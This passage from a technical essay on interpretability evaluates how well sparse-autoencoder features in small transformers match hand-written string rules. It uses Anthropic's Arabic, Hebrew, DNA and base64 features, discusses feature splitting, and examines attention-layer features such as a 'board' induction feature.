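As S grows, every term with S in its denominator shrinks towards zero, which leaves

$$r \approx \frac{H}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)}} = \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves this limit. The approximation is very close at a base rate of 0.13%. For the first invented feature, it gives √(0.81 × 0.68) = 0.742, which matches the exact formula to three decimal places. For the second feature, which catches the whole context but has a specificity of 13%, the approximation gives 0.361 and the exact formula gives 0.359.

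The square root also helps in interpreting an unfamiliar correlation. A correlation of 0.7 can come from a feature with perfect specificity that misses half of the context, or from a feature that catches everything but has false alarms in half of its firings. The number alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of error the feature makes. The correlation also depends on the base rate, as *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows for the yes-or-no case. In the collection with ten times as much Arabic, the first feature's correlation would rise from 0.74 to about 0.81.

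The approximation is only a guide when the feature keeps its graded activations. For a rare context and a rarely active feature, the correlation is then close to

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{context}} f(t)}{\sqrt{N \sum_t f(t)^2}}$$

where N is the number of tokens in the context. This differs from the yes-or-no value in two opposite ways.

Variation in activation among the hits lowers the correlation. Suppose a feature fires on every token of the context and nowhere else, with an activation of 1 on half of them and 9 on the other half. Specificity and sensitivity are both 100%, but the correlation is only 0.78, because a yes-or-no proxy cannot predict which tokens have the higher activation.

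Weak false alarms, however, lower the correlation less than the yes-or-no calculation implies. Suppose a feature fires at 5 on all 1,300 tokens of the context and at 0.5 on 1,300 other tokens. Its specificity is 50%, so the yes-or-no calculation gives √0.5, or about 0.71, but the graded correlation is above 0.99.

In the three-level example, the two effects nearly cancel, so the graded correlation is about 0.62 and the square-root formula gives 0.61. This agreement is a coincidence. With graded activations, solving the formula for sensitivity from a published correlation and specificity could give an answer that is far off.

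### How many tokens, and which ones

If a context has a base rate of 0.13%, a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains 1.3 tokens from it on average, and about 27% of such samples contain none. Estimating sensitivity requires many tokens from the context, whatever the total sample size. With 100 of them and a true sensitivity of 68%, the estimate would fall within about 9 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. With the 1,300 in the invented sample, this margin shrinks to 2.5 points, and with the roughly 52,000 in a sample of 40 million tokens, it shrinks to 0.4.

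These ranges assume that the tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If one long Arabic article supplies most of the context, the sample mainly shows how the feature behaves on that article. Taking only a few tokens from each document helps. For the examples in their feature browser, Bricken and colleagues took ten tokens from each passage, out of a total of 100 million.

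Random sampling is also a poor way to choose tokens for a person to read, because the feature would be off on most of them and fire weakly on most of the rest. For their manual ratings, Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range between zero and the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them, so that the rater saw every level of activation. The rater can then judge each band separately, but the pooled sample no longer has the proportions of the data. Sampling the three-level feature evenly would give an average specificity of 73%, compared with 55% by count and 85% by activation. Recovering the overall figure requires weighting each band by its number of tokens.

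Small samples within a band also make the estimate imprecise. If someone reads ten strong firings and all ten are in the context, the true false-alarm share could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 firings and no false alarms, the limit is 3%.

Bricken and colleagues faced a harder version of the weighting problem when they had Anthropic's language model Claude predict activations from a verbal description of each feature. About half of the test passages came from the activation intervals, so active tokens were greatly overrepresented. The principled correction weights each passage from an interval by the feature's firing rate times the share of its firings in that interval. But most of their features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so the correction puts nearly all the weight on the random passages, where the feature is almost always off. A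 description can then score well if it leads Claude to predict zero for almost all tokens, but not every one, while even a few false positives lower the score sharply. Bricken and colleagues put the corrected scores in an appendix and used the uncorrected ones for their main comparison.

A string rule largely avoids this dilemma because it can label every token. The overall figures then need no correction, and a person can use evenly spaced samples only to see what kind of text appears in each band.

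### Testing the measures themselves

A measure should give a lower score when the description of a neuron or feature gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 measures do this, starting with labels that fit a neuron and then damaging them. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in both tests.

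For example, in a sample of one million tokens, a feature that exactly matches a context covering 1,300 of them has the maximum score on every measure below before the damage.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specificity | 50% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% |
| Textbook specificity | 99.93% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 99.94% | 99.87% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
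| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low.

Specificity fails the extra labels test because broadening a rule can never lower the feature's specificity. This matters for string rules because Bricken and colleagues rely most on specificity. An Arabic feature would score at least as high against a rule that matched every non-Latin script as against a rule for Arabic script, and it would score 100% against a rule that matched every token. A high specificity is therefore impressive only if the rule's base rate is low. Sensitivity fails the opposite test, since deleting labels at random leaves it unchanged on average.

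Besides correlation and the F1 score, three other measures passed:

- Intersection over union is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, false alarms and misses. It always ranks features in the same order as the F1 score.
- Cosine similarity is the correlation without first subtracting the averages. It became unreliable when Oikarinen and colleagues added a constant to every activation, so they recommend correlation instead.
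- The area under the precision-recall curve combines the results for all thresholds. They usually calculated it by varying the threshold on the labels. Varying the threshold on the activation, which suits a yes-or-no rule, failed only when the concept covered about half of the inputs.

Accuracy failed, as did the area under the ROC curve, another common summary over all thresholds. The ROC area uses the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus the textbook specificity, so it has the same problem with rare contexts. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks rather than values, failed both tests because the many inputs with neither the concept nor an active neuron dominate the ranking.

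Simulations with perfectly matching neurons also agree with the square-root approximation. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled correlation to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale it fell by about 0.147 in both tests for a concept present in 0.1% of inputs. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, this is a fall of 0.29, from 1 to 0.71, which matches the predicted value, the square root of one half.

Sampling mattered as much as the choice of measure. Correlation passed both tests on random inputs but failed the extra labels test when half of the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations. In the simulations, that sample was 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If the extra labels cover 0.1% of inputs, 25 random inputs will usually include none of those, so the score won't change when the description becomes too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling active inputs is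 acceptable with a suitable correction, though Bricken and colleagues' experience shows that a small corrected sample may contain little information.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues do not claim that it makes a measure good. The tests damage labels at random, whereas a string rule tends to make the same mistake on every similar token. However, the results were very similar when the researchers replaced the random labels with real broader and narrower categories of images. They also checked how reliably each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using units whose correct concept was known, mostly from a model's final layer. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the F1 score and 0.67 for specificity alone. They caution that units in earlier layers may behave differently.

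## Four features tested by Anthropic: Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64

Bricken and colleagues compared four features from A/1, their dictionary of 4,096 features, with string rules. In each context they chose the most active feature, although others often fired in the same text. The correlations between feature and rule range from 0.8 for DNA to 0.38 for base64. A lower correlation does not necessarily mean a worse feature, because some mismatches come from mistakes in the rules and others from tokens that a second feature covers.

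The study gives no sensitivity figures, but a correlation with a yes-or-no rule sets a lower limit on sensitivity. In the approximation for graded activations, the correlation is the total activation of the hits divided by √(N Σ f(t)²), where N is the number of tokens in the context. If there are H hits, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total activation to the square root of H Σ f(t)², however unevenly the activation is spread. The correlation is therefore at most √(H/N), and H/N is the sensitivity:

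$$\text{sensitivity} \geq r^2$$

False alarms and uneven activation both lower r, so the true sensitivity can be well above this limit.

### Arabic script

The feature A/1/3450 activates on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it, about 620 times the script's base rate of 0.13%. The share is 25% at the weakest activations, still about 190 times the base rate, and reaches 98% at activations above 5. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by its activation, Arabic script accounted for most of the total.

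Some of the other 19% of firings count as false alarms only because the rule is wrong. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a dissertation that reprints the study, gives the example of a newline on which the feature fires. The rule rejects newlines, along with spaces and shared punctuation. Nobody counted how many false alarms are of this kind. According to the study, the model or the autoencoder may also be at fault in the weak activations.

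The correlation with the rule is 0.74 over 40 million tokens, so the feature fires on at least 55% of the tokens that the rule marks. But in the random examples that Bricken and colleagues looked at, it does not fire on five occurrences of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, fires on exactly those five.

The study doesn't explain why "al-" should have its own feature. A plausible reason is that Arabic writes the article as part of the following word, so the next token after "al-" has to continue that word, while a space or a full stop can also follow most other Arabic tokens. A separate feature would let the model make a different prediction after "al-". Five examples are too few to establish that A/1/3134 always takes over at "al-", but a rule could easily settle the question, since the prefix is a fixed string.

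Other gaps come from the tokenizer. When it splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. After the byte \xd8, the model has to predict a byte that completes the letter, whereas after the completed letter it has to predict the start of another letter, a space or a punctuation mark.

Bricken and colleagues found the same alternation in other scripts, using the smallest dictionary, A/0. The tokenizer usually splits a Tamil character into a prefix that roughly identifies the Unicode block and a suffix that identifies the character, and the model alternates between a prefix feature and a suffix feature. Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own tokens while others are split. One feature fires on both complete characters and the suffixes of split ones, and another fires on prefixes. This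 grouping makes sense for predicting text, because a complete character and a suffix can both be followed by a new complete character or prefix.

A/1/3450 therefore predictably does not fire on first bytes, and the scoring can allow for this. The rule can label only the token that completes each character, so that first bytes no longer count as misses, or one can count a character as detected if the feature fires on any of its tokens. Both methods still leave the misses at "al-", which do not result from the tokenizer splitting a character.

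Like Anthropic's Arabic feature, features in other models can have high specificity but incomplete sensitivity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a feature that activates mostly on apostrophes, especially at higher activations, but not on all of them. A rule can identify apostrophes without Unicode heuristics, so errors in the rule can hardly explain those misses.

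### Hebrew script

The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of only 0.55 with its rule, even though the rule works the same way as the Arabic one. This correlation implies a sensitivity of at least 30%. The feature is highly specific to Hebrew at high activations, but at low activations it also fires on other text, especially in other languages with non-Latin scripts.

Some strong activations are also on text that doesn't match the rule. Bricken and colleagues found that a significant share of these seem to be on spaces, punctuation and other common characters, which the rule rejects here too.

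Bricken and colleagues suggest that a companion feature, A/1/1016, accounts for some of the main feature's misses. It fires on the byte \xd7, the first half of every Hebrew letter, and predicts the byte that completes the letter.

An invented example shows how much these two effects could lower the correlation of a feature that behaves sensibly. Suppose that every Hebrew word has five letters, that the tokenizer splits each letter into two bytes, and that a space follows each word. A word and its space then make eleven tokens:

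| Tokens | Number | Rule | Feature |
|---|---:|---|---|
| First bytes (\xd7) | 5 | on | off |
| Second bytes | 5 | on | on |
| Space | 1 | off | on |

The feature's specificity is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and its sensitivity is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If its activation is the same every time it fires, its correlation with the rule is about 0.65, even though it does not fire on any other script. If it had not fired on the space, the correlation would be 0.71.

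The measured 0.55 is lower than either figure, even though the example assumes the worst case, in which every letter is split. The remaining difference would have to come from other causes, such as weak firings on other scripts, variation in activation strength, or Hebrew tokens that the feature misses for unknown reasons. The study does not separate these causes. Scoring only completed letters and leaving out shared characters would show how much of the shortfall comes from the rule and the tokenizer.

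### DNA sequences

A/1/2937 fires on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, such as CCTGGTACTGTACG. It is the only DNA feature in A/1, so no related feature complicates the comparison. Bricken and colleagues found that the rule's scores were mostly clearly positive or clearly negative. When scores above zero count as DNA, the rule's correlation with the feature is 0.8, the highest of the four. The feature therefore fires on at least 64% of what the rule marks as DNA.

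All ten random examples with activations above 6 are DNA sequences, although ten examples are too few to rule out a moderate share of false positives. At lower activations, the feature often fires where the rule doesn't match. From the correlation alone, one might conclude that the feature's weak activations have little to do with DNA.

To find out, Bricken and colleagues arranged random examples in a grid by level of activation (four levels, including zero) and by whether the rule fires. The grid separates agreements from disagreements at each level, and a person can read the text in each cell. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature correctly activated on a DNA sequence outside the rule's strict four-letter vocabulary.

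One such example contains the triplets "TGG AGT". The rule fails there because of the space. Suppose that the tokenizer attaches the space to the letters after it, and that each token has an invented frequency of one in a million:

| Stretch | Score |
|---|---:|
| "TGG" | +9.7 |
| " AGT" | −13.4 |
| "TGG AGT" | −3.7 |

In a sequence printed entirely in triplets, no run is long enough to offset the spaces. Every token after the first includes a space and scores about −13, so the rule would reject every triplet after the first. The feature can fire on all of these tokens, and each would then count as a false alarm in the comparison.

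The rule and the feature also differ on the string "5'-TCT". Biologists write 5' to mark one end of a DNA strand, and the sequence follows the hyphen. The feature already fires on the token "'-", which contains no DNA letters. Bricken and colleagues consider this useful because DNA should come next, and an ablation confirmed that the feature helps the model predict the letters that follow.

The DNA rule checks whether the text up to the current token looks like DNA, while the feature's activation on "'-" is useful because the *next* token will probably be DNA. Inside a long sequence both conditions hold, so the rule and the feature disagree mainly at the edges. Bricken and colleagues note that one can describe every feature in a one-layer model both by the text that activates it and by the tokens it makes more likely. For example, A/0/341 fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose,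 but it also fires on "this" and "special". A rule for the word "the" would count the last two as errors, though all three words tend to come before a mathematical noun.

The grid also contains a case where the rule fires but the feature does not. The text is real DNA, and the feature starts to fire on the next token. More generally, the feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. This delay is reasonable because a few capital letters could still be an abbreviation.

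The rule also usually starts late, on the second token, because it requires at least two tokens. The comparison therefore records a miss only when the feature starts later than the rule. One or two missed tokens can be a large part of a short sequence but hardly matter in a sequence of 100.

The grid is good evidence that the rule is stricter than the feature. It doesn't give an error rate, because that would require weighting each cell by its number of tokens. A reader who expects DNA may also accept doubtful cases. Using written criteria and a reader who doesn't know the feature's activation would reduce that risk.

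### Base64

A/1/2357 fires on base64, but its correlation with the base64 rule is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues still describe the feature as quite specific to base64 and attribute the low correlation mostly to the rule being too broad. They give the example of hexadecimal strings, which the rule also accepts. A/1/2357 need not fire on these because the model has another feature, A/1/3817, for predicting them.

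On this account, the base64 feature is correctly silent on hexadecimal strings, but its silence is counted as a miss. Suppose the researchers cut the score at zero, and the feature fired at constant strength and only on tokens that the rule marks. A correlation of 0.38 would then mean a sensitivity of roughly 0.38², or 14%, so the rule would mark about seven tokens for every one the feature fires on.

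A rule this broad also can't show that A/1/2357 distinguishes base64 from hexadecimal. Stronger evidence for that comes from reading random examples at each activation level and from the existence of a separate hexadecimal feature.

The rule can also be too narrow. Bricken illustrates the base64 context with the code at the end of a YouTube link, dQw4w9WgXcQ. Such codes use a variant of base64 that replaces + and / with a hyphen and an underscore, because + and / have special uses in web addresses. This code passes because it contains neither replacement, but more than a quarter of random codes of that length would contain at least one, which would lower their score sharply.

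The correlation may also be low because the researchers did not cut the base64 scores at zero, as they did for Arabic and DNA. The study does not specify whether they did. Without a cut, differences between the scores of ordinary tokens would also affect the correlation. Suppose 0.1% of tokens are base64 and all score +30, while the others average −20 with a standard deviation of 10. Even a perfect on-off feature would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with these scores. This example shows only that the choice matters, since the actual distribution could be quite different and long strings can score far above +30.

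The feature also misses some base64 text. In one of the random examples, it stays off on the single digits 2, 4, 7 and 9 inside a base64 string. The rule correctly counts these digits as base64, because they are part of the string. To explain the misses, Bricken and colleagues compared how dictionaries of different sizes represent base64.

### How one base64 feature became three

The smallest dictionary, A/0, has 512 features, and only one of them is for base64. This feature, A/0/45, seems to activate on all tokens of base64 strings. In A/1, three features share the same territory, and in the still larger A/2 there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. The three features in A/1 together seem to cover the activations of A/0/45:

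- A/1/2357 fires preferentially on letters in base64.
- A/1/2364 fires preferentially on digits in base64.
- A/1/1544 fires on base64 that encodes ASCII text, which is text made up of unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation.

The digit feature exists because of the tokenizer. The letter and digit features make largely the same next tokens more likely, except that the digit feature raises the probability of digits much less. The tokenizer joins the two digits in "89" into one token, so it would split the base64 string "Bq89mp" into [Bq][89][mp] and never into [Bq][8][9][mp]. A single-digit token therefore can't be followed by another single-digit token. Even in a random string, the way the tokenizer has divided the text gives the model some information about what comes next.

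Ten of the 64 characters in base64 are digits, so a model without this information would expect a digit next about 16% of the time. A model that can rule digits out can multiply the probability of each of the other 54 characters by 64/54, or about 1.19, which reduces its prediction error by log(64/54), or 0.17, after each lone digit. The real figure would differ somewhat because many tokens contain several characters, but the gain is regular and comes on text that is otherwise hard to predict.

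This also changes how to interpret A/1/2357 not firing at 2, 4, 7 and 9. A rule for "base64" counts these as misses, but a rule for "letters in base64" would count them as correct. The activation of A/1/2357 alone doesn't show which label is better, but comparing it with A/1/2364 does.

The third feature was harder to identify because there was no obvious pattern in its activations. The first clue was that A/1/1544 responded particularly to the token ICAgICAg. In base64 this encodes six spaces in a row, as one can check by hand. A space is the byte 00100000. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into groups of six, and writes each group as one character. For three spaces the groups are

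$$001000 \quad 000010 \quad 000000 \quad 100000$$

or 8, 2, 0 and 32 as ordinary numbers. Counting from zero through the base64 alphabet, which begins with A–Z followed by a–z, these are the characters I, C, A and g. Six spaces give ICAg twice.

Four base64 characters encode three bytes, so a decoder has to start at the beginning of a group of four. An excerpt from the middle of a string can begin anywhere within a group, which makes the encoded text harder to recognise. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for the substring of each example that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters. The strongest examples for feature A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode as ASCII, but none of the strongest examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

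A search for the best substring will find some printable text by chance, so the comparison with the other two features is important. If the matches were due to chance, they would be similar for all three features. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so three random bytes are all printable about 5% of the time. With four possible starting points and a long string, short matches would be common, but long ones would not, since the probability falls to about 0.013% for nine bytes in a row.

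A one-layer transformer can tell encoded text from other base64 without having to decode anything. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit. In a group of four base64 characters, this fixes one bit in each of the first three, leaving each with 32 possible values instead of 64. The first character of every group must be one of A–Z or a–f. Common sequences such as double spaces make the encoded text still more regular. The model could detect these differences from which tokens occur, without any representation of the original text.

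The evidence for the ASCII label is still weaker than for the four main features, because it comes only from the strongest activations. A string rule could test the label on every base64 token in the data. The rule would decode the text up to each token from all four starting points and measure how much of the result is printable, and one could then compare its output with A/1/1544. The comparison should include only base64 tokens, because the rule's errors on hexadecimal strings and ordinary words could obscure the result.

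### What feature splitting means for the comparison

Features other than base64 also split across dictionaries. To trace these splits, Bricken and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between two features' activations, first on the tokens where one feature fires and then on the tokens where the other fires. They linked the pair if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. Features from larger dictionaries are generally more specific, but the links do not form a simple tree, because features in one dictionary can both split and merge to form those in the next.

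The finer distinctions often correspond to differences in what the model predicts. The A/0 feature for "the" in mathematical prose makes general continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. A/2 has a version for machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra and topology, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Autoencoder training uses no information about predictions, so these differences are evidence that at least some splits reflect something in the model.

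Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that many of these features occur in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would then return one broad feature for each cluster. The three base64 features are consistent with this conjecture, since their directions in the dictionary are similar. Their encoder weights, which determine when each feature fires, are also similar but point further apart, which helps keep the features from firing on each other's tokens.

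However, the training objective can favor splitting even when the model has no additional features. Suppose the neuron activity on a base64 digit is the sum of a "base64" direction and a "digit" direction, at right angles and each of length one. Two general features can reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, which gives a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. A single feature for digits in base64 can reconstruct it equally well by pointing along the sum. Dictionary directions have length one, so this feature's activation has to be √2, and the penalty is proportional to only about 1.41.

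Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the many features that respond to one token in one context, including more than a hundred for "the" in one of their larger dictionaries. The sparsity penalty may favour such features over separate ones for "the" and the subject, even though separate ones would require fewer features overall. They think the model probably uses some combined features, because adding the effects of "the" and "physics" raises the probability of everything that follows "the" and everything common in physics, while a combined feature can single out the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

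That argument applies less well to digits in base64. Two single digits are never adjacent in this tokenization, whatever the context, so a general feature for lone digits could lower the scores of digits everywhere. Adding its effect to that of a general base64 feature would give nearly the right prediction. The low support for digits from A/1/2364 shows that the MLP block's output differs on these tokens, but it doesn't show that the model represents "digit in base64" as a single unit.

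Later theoretical work has clarified the role of the training objective. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning recovers features stably when switching one off does not change the range of values the others can take. A broad concept and a special case of it violate this condition, because the special case cannot be present when the concept is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a data distribution for which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features. Adding features can therefore improve a dictionary's score without improving understanding.

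Whether splitting ever stops seems to depend on the penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this with small networks trained to determine whether certain sets of bits contained an odd number of ones, a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the networks' hidden layer. The number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising with the weakest penalty. The features disappeared with the strongest penalty.

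In language models there is less sign of a limit on the number of features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. The number of live features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and a further check indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting features rather than discovering new ones. A method that divides up the model's weights instead of its activations levelled off at 6,500 to 7,000 components. Anthropic's researchers had already conceded, in a January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features".

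The sensitivity measured with a string rule therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. Tested against a base64 rule, A/0/45 would probably have fewer misses than A/1/2357, even though both features come from the same transformer. Low sensitivity in a large dictionary is thus weak evidence that the model fails to detect the context. Specificity is less affected, because a narrower feature can still fire only within the broad context.

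Splitting is also different from absorption, though both cause misses. In *Tree SAE* (2026)'s example of splitting, a dictionary might have one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general. In its example of absorption, a general feature for female names doesn't fire on "Lily" because a feature for that name fires there. The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, doesn't fire at "al-", which looks more like absorption because it otherwise covers the script broadly. Confirming this would require evidence that A/1/3134 carries the general Arabic content there as well as the information specific to the prefix.

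To allow for companion features, one can score several features together, counting the group as on whenever any member is on. For base64, the group would be the three features in A/1. Its sensitivity cannot be lower than that of A/1/2357 alone, so an improvement by itself proves little, and a large enough group could cover any context. The test is informative if the group is chosen before looking at the misses and its specificity remains high. Bricken and colleagues did not report the group's score or the correlation of A/1/2357 with a rule that excludes hexadecimal strings. These two figures would show how much of the low correlation comes from the breadth of the rule and how much from splitting.

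### The four results side by side

False alarms here are tokens where only the feature is on, and misses are tokens where only the rule is on. The explanations come from Bricken and colleagues.

| Context and feature | Rule | Correlation | Main direction of mismatch | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | All characters are in Arabic Unicode blocks | 0.74 | Misses, with some false alarms at low activations | A/1/3134 fires at "al-" and A/1/3399 on first bytes; the rule rejects shared characters such as newlines |
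| Hebrew script, A/1/416 | All characters are in Hebrew Unicode blocks | 0.55 | Both | A/1/1016 fires on the byte \xd7; the rule rejects shared spaces and punctuation |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | Resembles a random string of A, C, G and T, over at least two tokens | 0.8 | False alarms | The rule is too strict about spaces, punctuation and missing bases |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | Resembles a random string of the 64 characters | 0.38 | Misses | The rule is too broad and accepts hexadecimal strings; A/1/2364 and A/1/1544 cover part of the context |

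## Rules that look back over the text

A rule for DNA or Arabic mostly checks the characters at or just before the current token. Rules for other features have to check text much further back, for example to see whether a word has appeared before. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues, tested three such rules on features from GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer. The study also covers GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. All three models are far smaller than current ones.

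Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on attention blocks instead of MLP blocks. An attention block consists of several heads. At token t, each head computes a weighted average of vectors v from the tokens up to and including t:

$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The attention weights a are never negative and sum to one. The GELU-2L autoencoder takes as input the averages from all the heads in the second layer, joined into one list of numbers, and its dictionary has 16,384 features. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a weighted sum of this list plus a constant, so for given attention weights it can be split into contributions from each head and each earlier token. Someone who writes a rule is guessing which earlier word matters, and they can use the split to check whether that word contributed.

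### "Board", "Which" and pets

The first feature seems to detect that the text is about to repeat "board". Language models often copy earlier text through induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an induction head attends to the token b that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token a, and makes b more likely as the next token. For example, after "The motherboard failed, so he ordered another mother", such a head would attend to the earlier "board". The rule marks a token if the same token occurred earlier directly before "board". For this strict pattern, a program only has to list the tokens that have come directly before "board" and check whether the current token is on the list.

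The rule also matches some inexact repetitions, but it ignores everything else that has followed the token. If "board" follows a token once early in the text, the rule marks every later occurrence of that token, regardless of what usually comes next.

In the specificity plot, nearly all activations above the weakest were on "board" repetitions, and the tokens the rule marked supplied most of the feature's total activation. Some of the false alarms at medium activations were inexact repetitions that the rule had missed. Splitting the activation by source also supports the label. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation over 10 million tokens. At activations above 5, earlier "board" tokens accounted for more than 99.9%.

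The second feature fires in questions that begin with "Which", and it raises the scores of question marks. Its rule marks up to ten tokens after "Which" and stops at punctuation. In "Which of the candidates, if any, supports the plan?" the rule stops at the first comma, although the question continues. In "Which is why I left." it marks words that are not part of a question. Continuing past commas would fix the first mistake. The rule could avoid the second by looking ahead for a question mark, but the model has no access to later tokens.

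This feature was also highly specific at high activations and less so at low ones. At activations between 2 and 4, every false alarm was in a question that began with a lowercase "which", which the rule missed because it required a capital letter. Unlike the "board" feature, this one is computed by several heads. Together they rely on earlier "Which" tokens, which accounted for over half of the variance in the feature's activation, and for over 95% at activations above 2.

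The third feature fires in text about pets. Its rule marks every token that comes after a word from a handmade list, which includes "dog", "pet" and "canine". Once a listed word has appeared, the rule marks even a "the", which partly solves the problem with word lists for topics such as fantasy games. However, the rule never switches off, so a restaurant review that mentions a hot dog counts as pet text from that point on. The rule also misses a story about a hamster if it contains no listed word, and it misses the part of an article about dogs that comes before the first listed word.

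The pets feature still showed high specificity against this crude rule. One likely reason is that an attention head can work similarly, by attending to earlier pet words and passing the information to every later token. Listed pet words accounted for most of the variance in the feature's activation, and for over 90% of it at activations above 2.

A rule that marks more tokens makes high specificity easier to achieve. Suppose 5% of passages contain a listed word, which appears on average halfway through. The rule would then mark 2.5% of all tokens, and a feature that fired at random would have a specificity of 2.5%. High specificity would still be informative, but sensitivity would be hard to interpret, because the feature could correctly be off for most of the restaurant review. The study's sensitivity check covers only the "board" feature.

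### The 68 misses

In a sample of one million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 that the "board" rule marked even though the feature was off. They read all 68. Each fitted the pattern, but they judged that "board" was clearly not a sensible next token. Often a stronger repetition pointed to a different token.

One of their examples is program code in which an opening bracket and quotation mark come before "board" in the first line and before "on" in each later line. After a few lines, "on" is clearly the better guess for what comes next, but the rule keeps marking the bracket and quotation mark because "board" once followed them.

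The rule describes a pattern in the earlier text, while the feature seems to track a prediction about the next token. In the "motherboard" sentence the two agree, because "board" followed the only earlier "mother". In the code, the rule matches but the feature doesn't fire, and firing would make the model's prediction worse. The comparison still counts this as a miss.

An ablation supports this interpretation. When the researchers set the feature to zero wherever it fired in 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in prediction error came from places where "board" was the next token.

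The way attention works suggests how the feature could stay off in these cases. Suppose its activation is 10 times the attention on earlier "board" tokens, minus 3, with negative results replaced by zero. These numbers are invented:

| Earlier text | Attention on "board" | Activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| "mother" came once before "board" | 0.9 | 6 |
| An opening quotation mark came once before "board" and five times before "on" | 0.15 | 0 |

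In the second case the head divides its attention among six earlier tokens, so "board" receives too little to activate the feature.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of such competition in other features. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, they studied autoencoder features for individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small. One feature normally fires on "com" when "://" came earlier, as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature stays off, even though the pattern is present. In a broader test on first-layer features, they put a distracting word before text that activated each feature. The average activation fell, and fell further as they added more copies of the word.

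Friedman and colleagues point out that such exceptions are hard to discover from a feature's strongest examples. A rule written from those examples will therefore tend to include the condition that turns the feature on and omit the conditions that keep it off. Reading the cases the rule gets wrong is one way to find the missing conditions.

A better rule for "board" could count how often each continuation has occurred. If x is the current token, its score would be

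$$\frac{\text{earlier occurrences of } x \text{ followed by "board"}}{\text{all earlier occurrences of } x}$$

This gives 1 for "mother" and 1/6 for the quotation mark in the table, so a threshold of one half would mark only "mother". The new rule would need testing on fresh text, since the misses suggested the change. It would also help to check the model's probability for "board" at the 68 tokens, because the people who judged that "board" was not a sensible continuation already knew which hypothesis they were testing.

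The number of misses alone does not determine the sensitivity, which would be 50% with 68 hits and 90% with 612. The correlation between the feature and the rule was 0.50 over a million tokens, which guarantees only that the sensitivity was at least 25%. But if the readers were right about the misses, neither sensitivity nor correlation measures how well the feature works, because correctly staying off at those tokens lowers both.

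The writer of a rule must also choose how much text has to repeat. The "board" rule requires one matching token, but two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small respond differently to a single match. On random repeated text, the first head gave the predicted token less than 0.3 of its attention on average when one preceding token matched, and over 0.7 when at least two did. The second head gave it 0.7 with only one match. Kissane and colleagues then took real text in which at least two tokens matched and altered it so that only one did. The first head's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second's stayed at 0.43. A one-token rule would therefore produce many apparent misses for a feature that depends on the first head.

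### Testing rival descriptions

Even if a feature matches the "board" rule well, a broader description may also fit. The feature might respond to any repetition, whatever token comes next. Specificity could not reveal that the "board" rule was too narrow, because broadening a rule never lowers its specificity.

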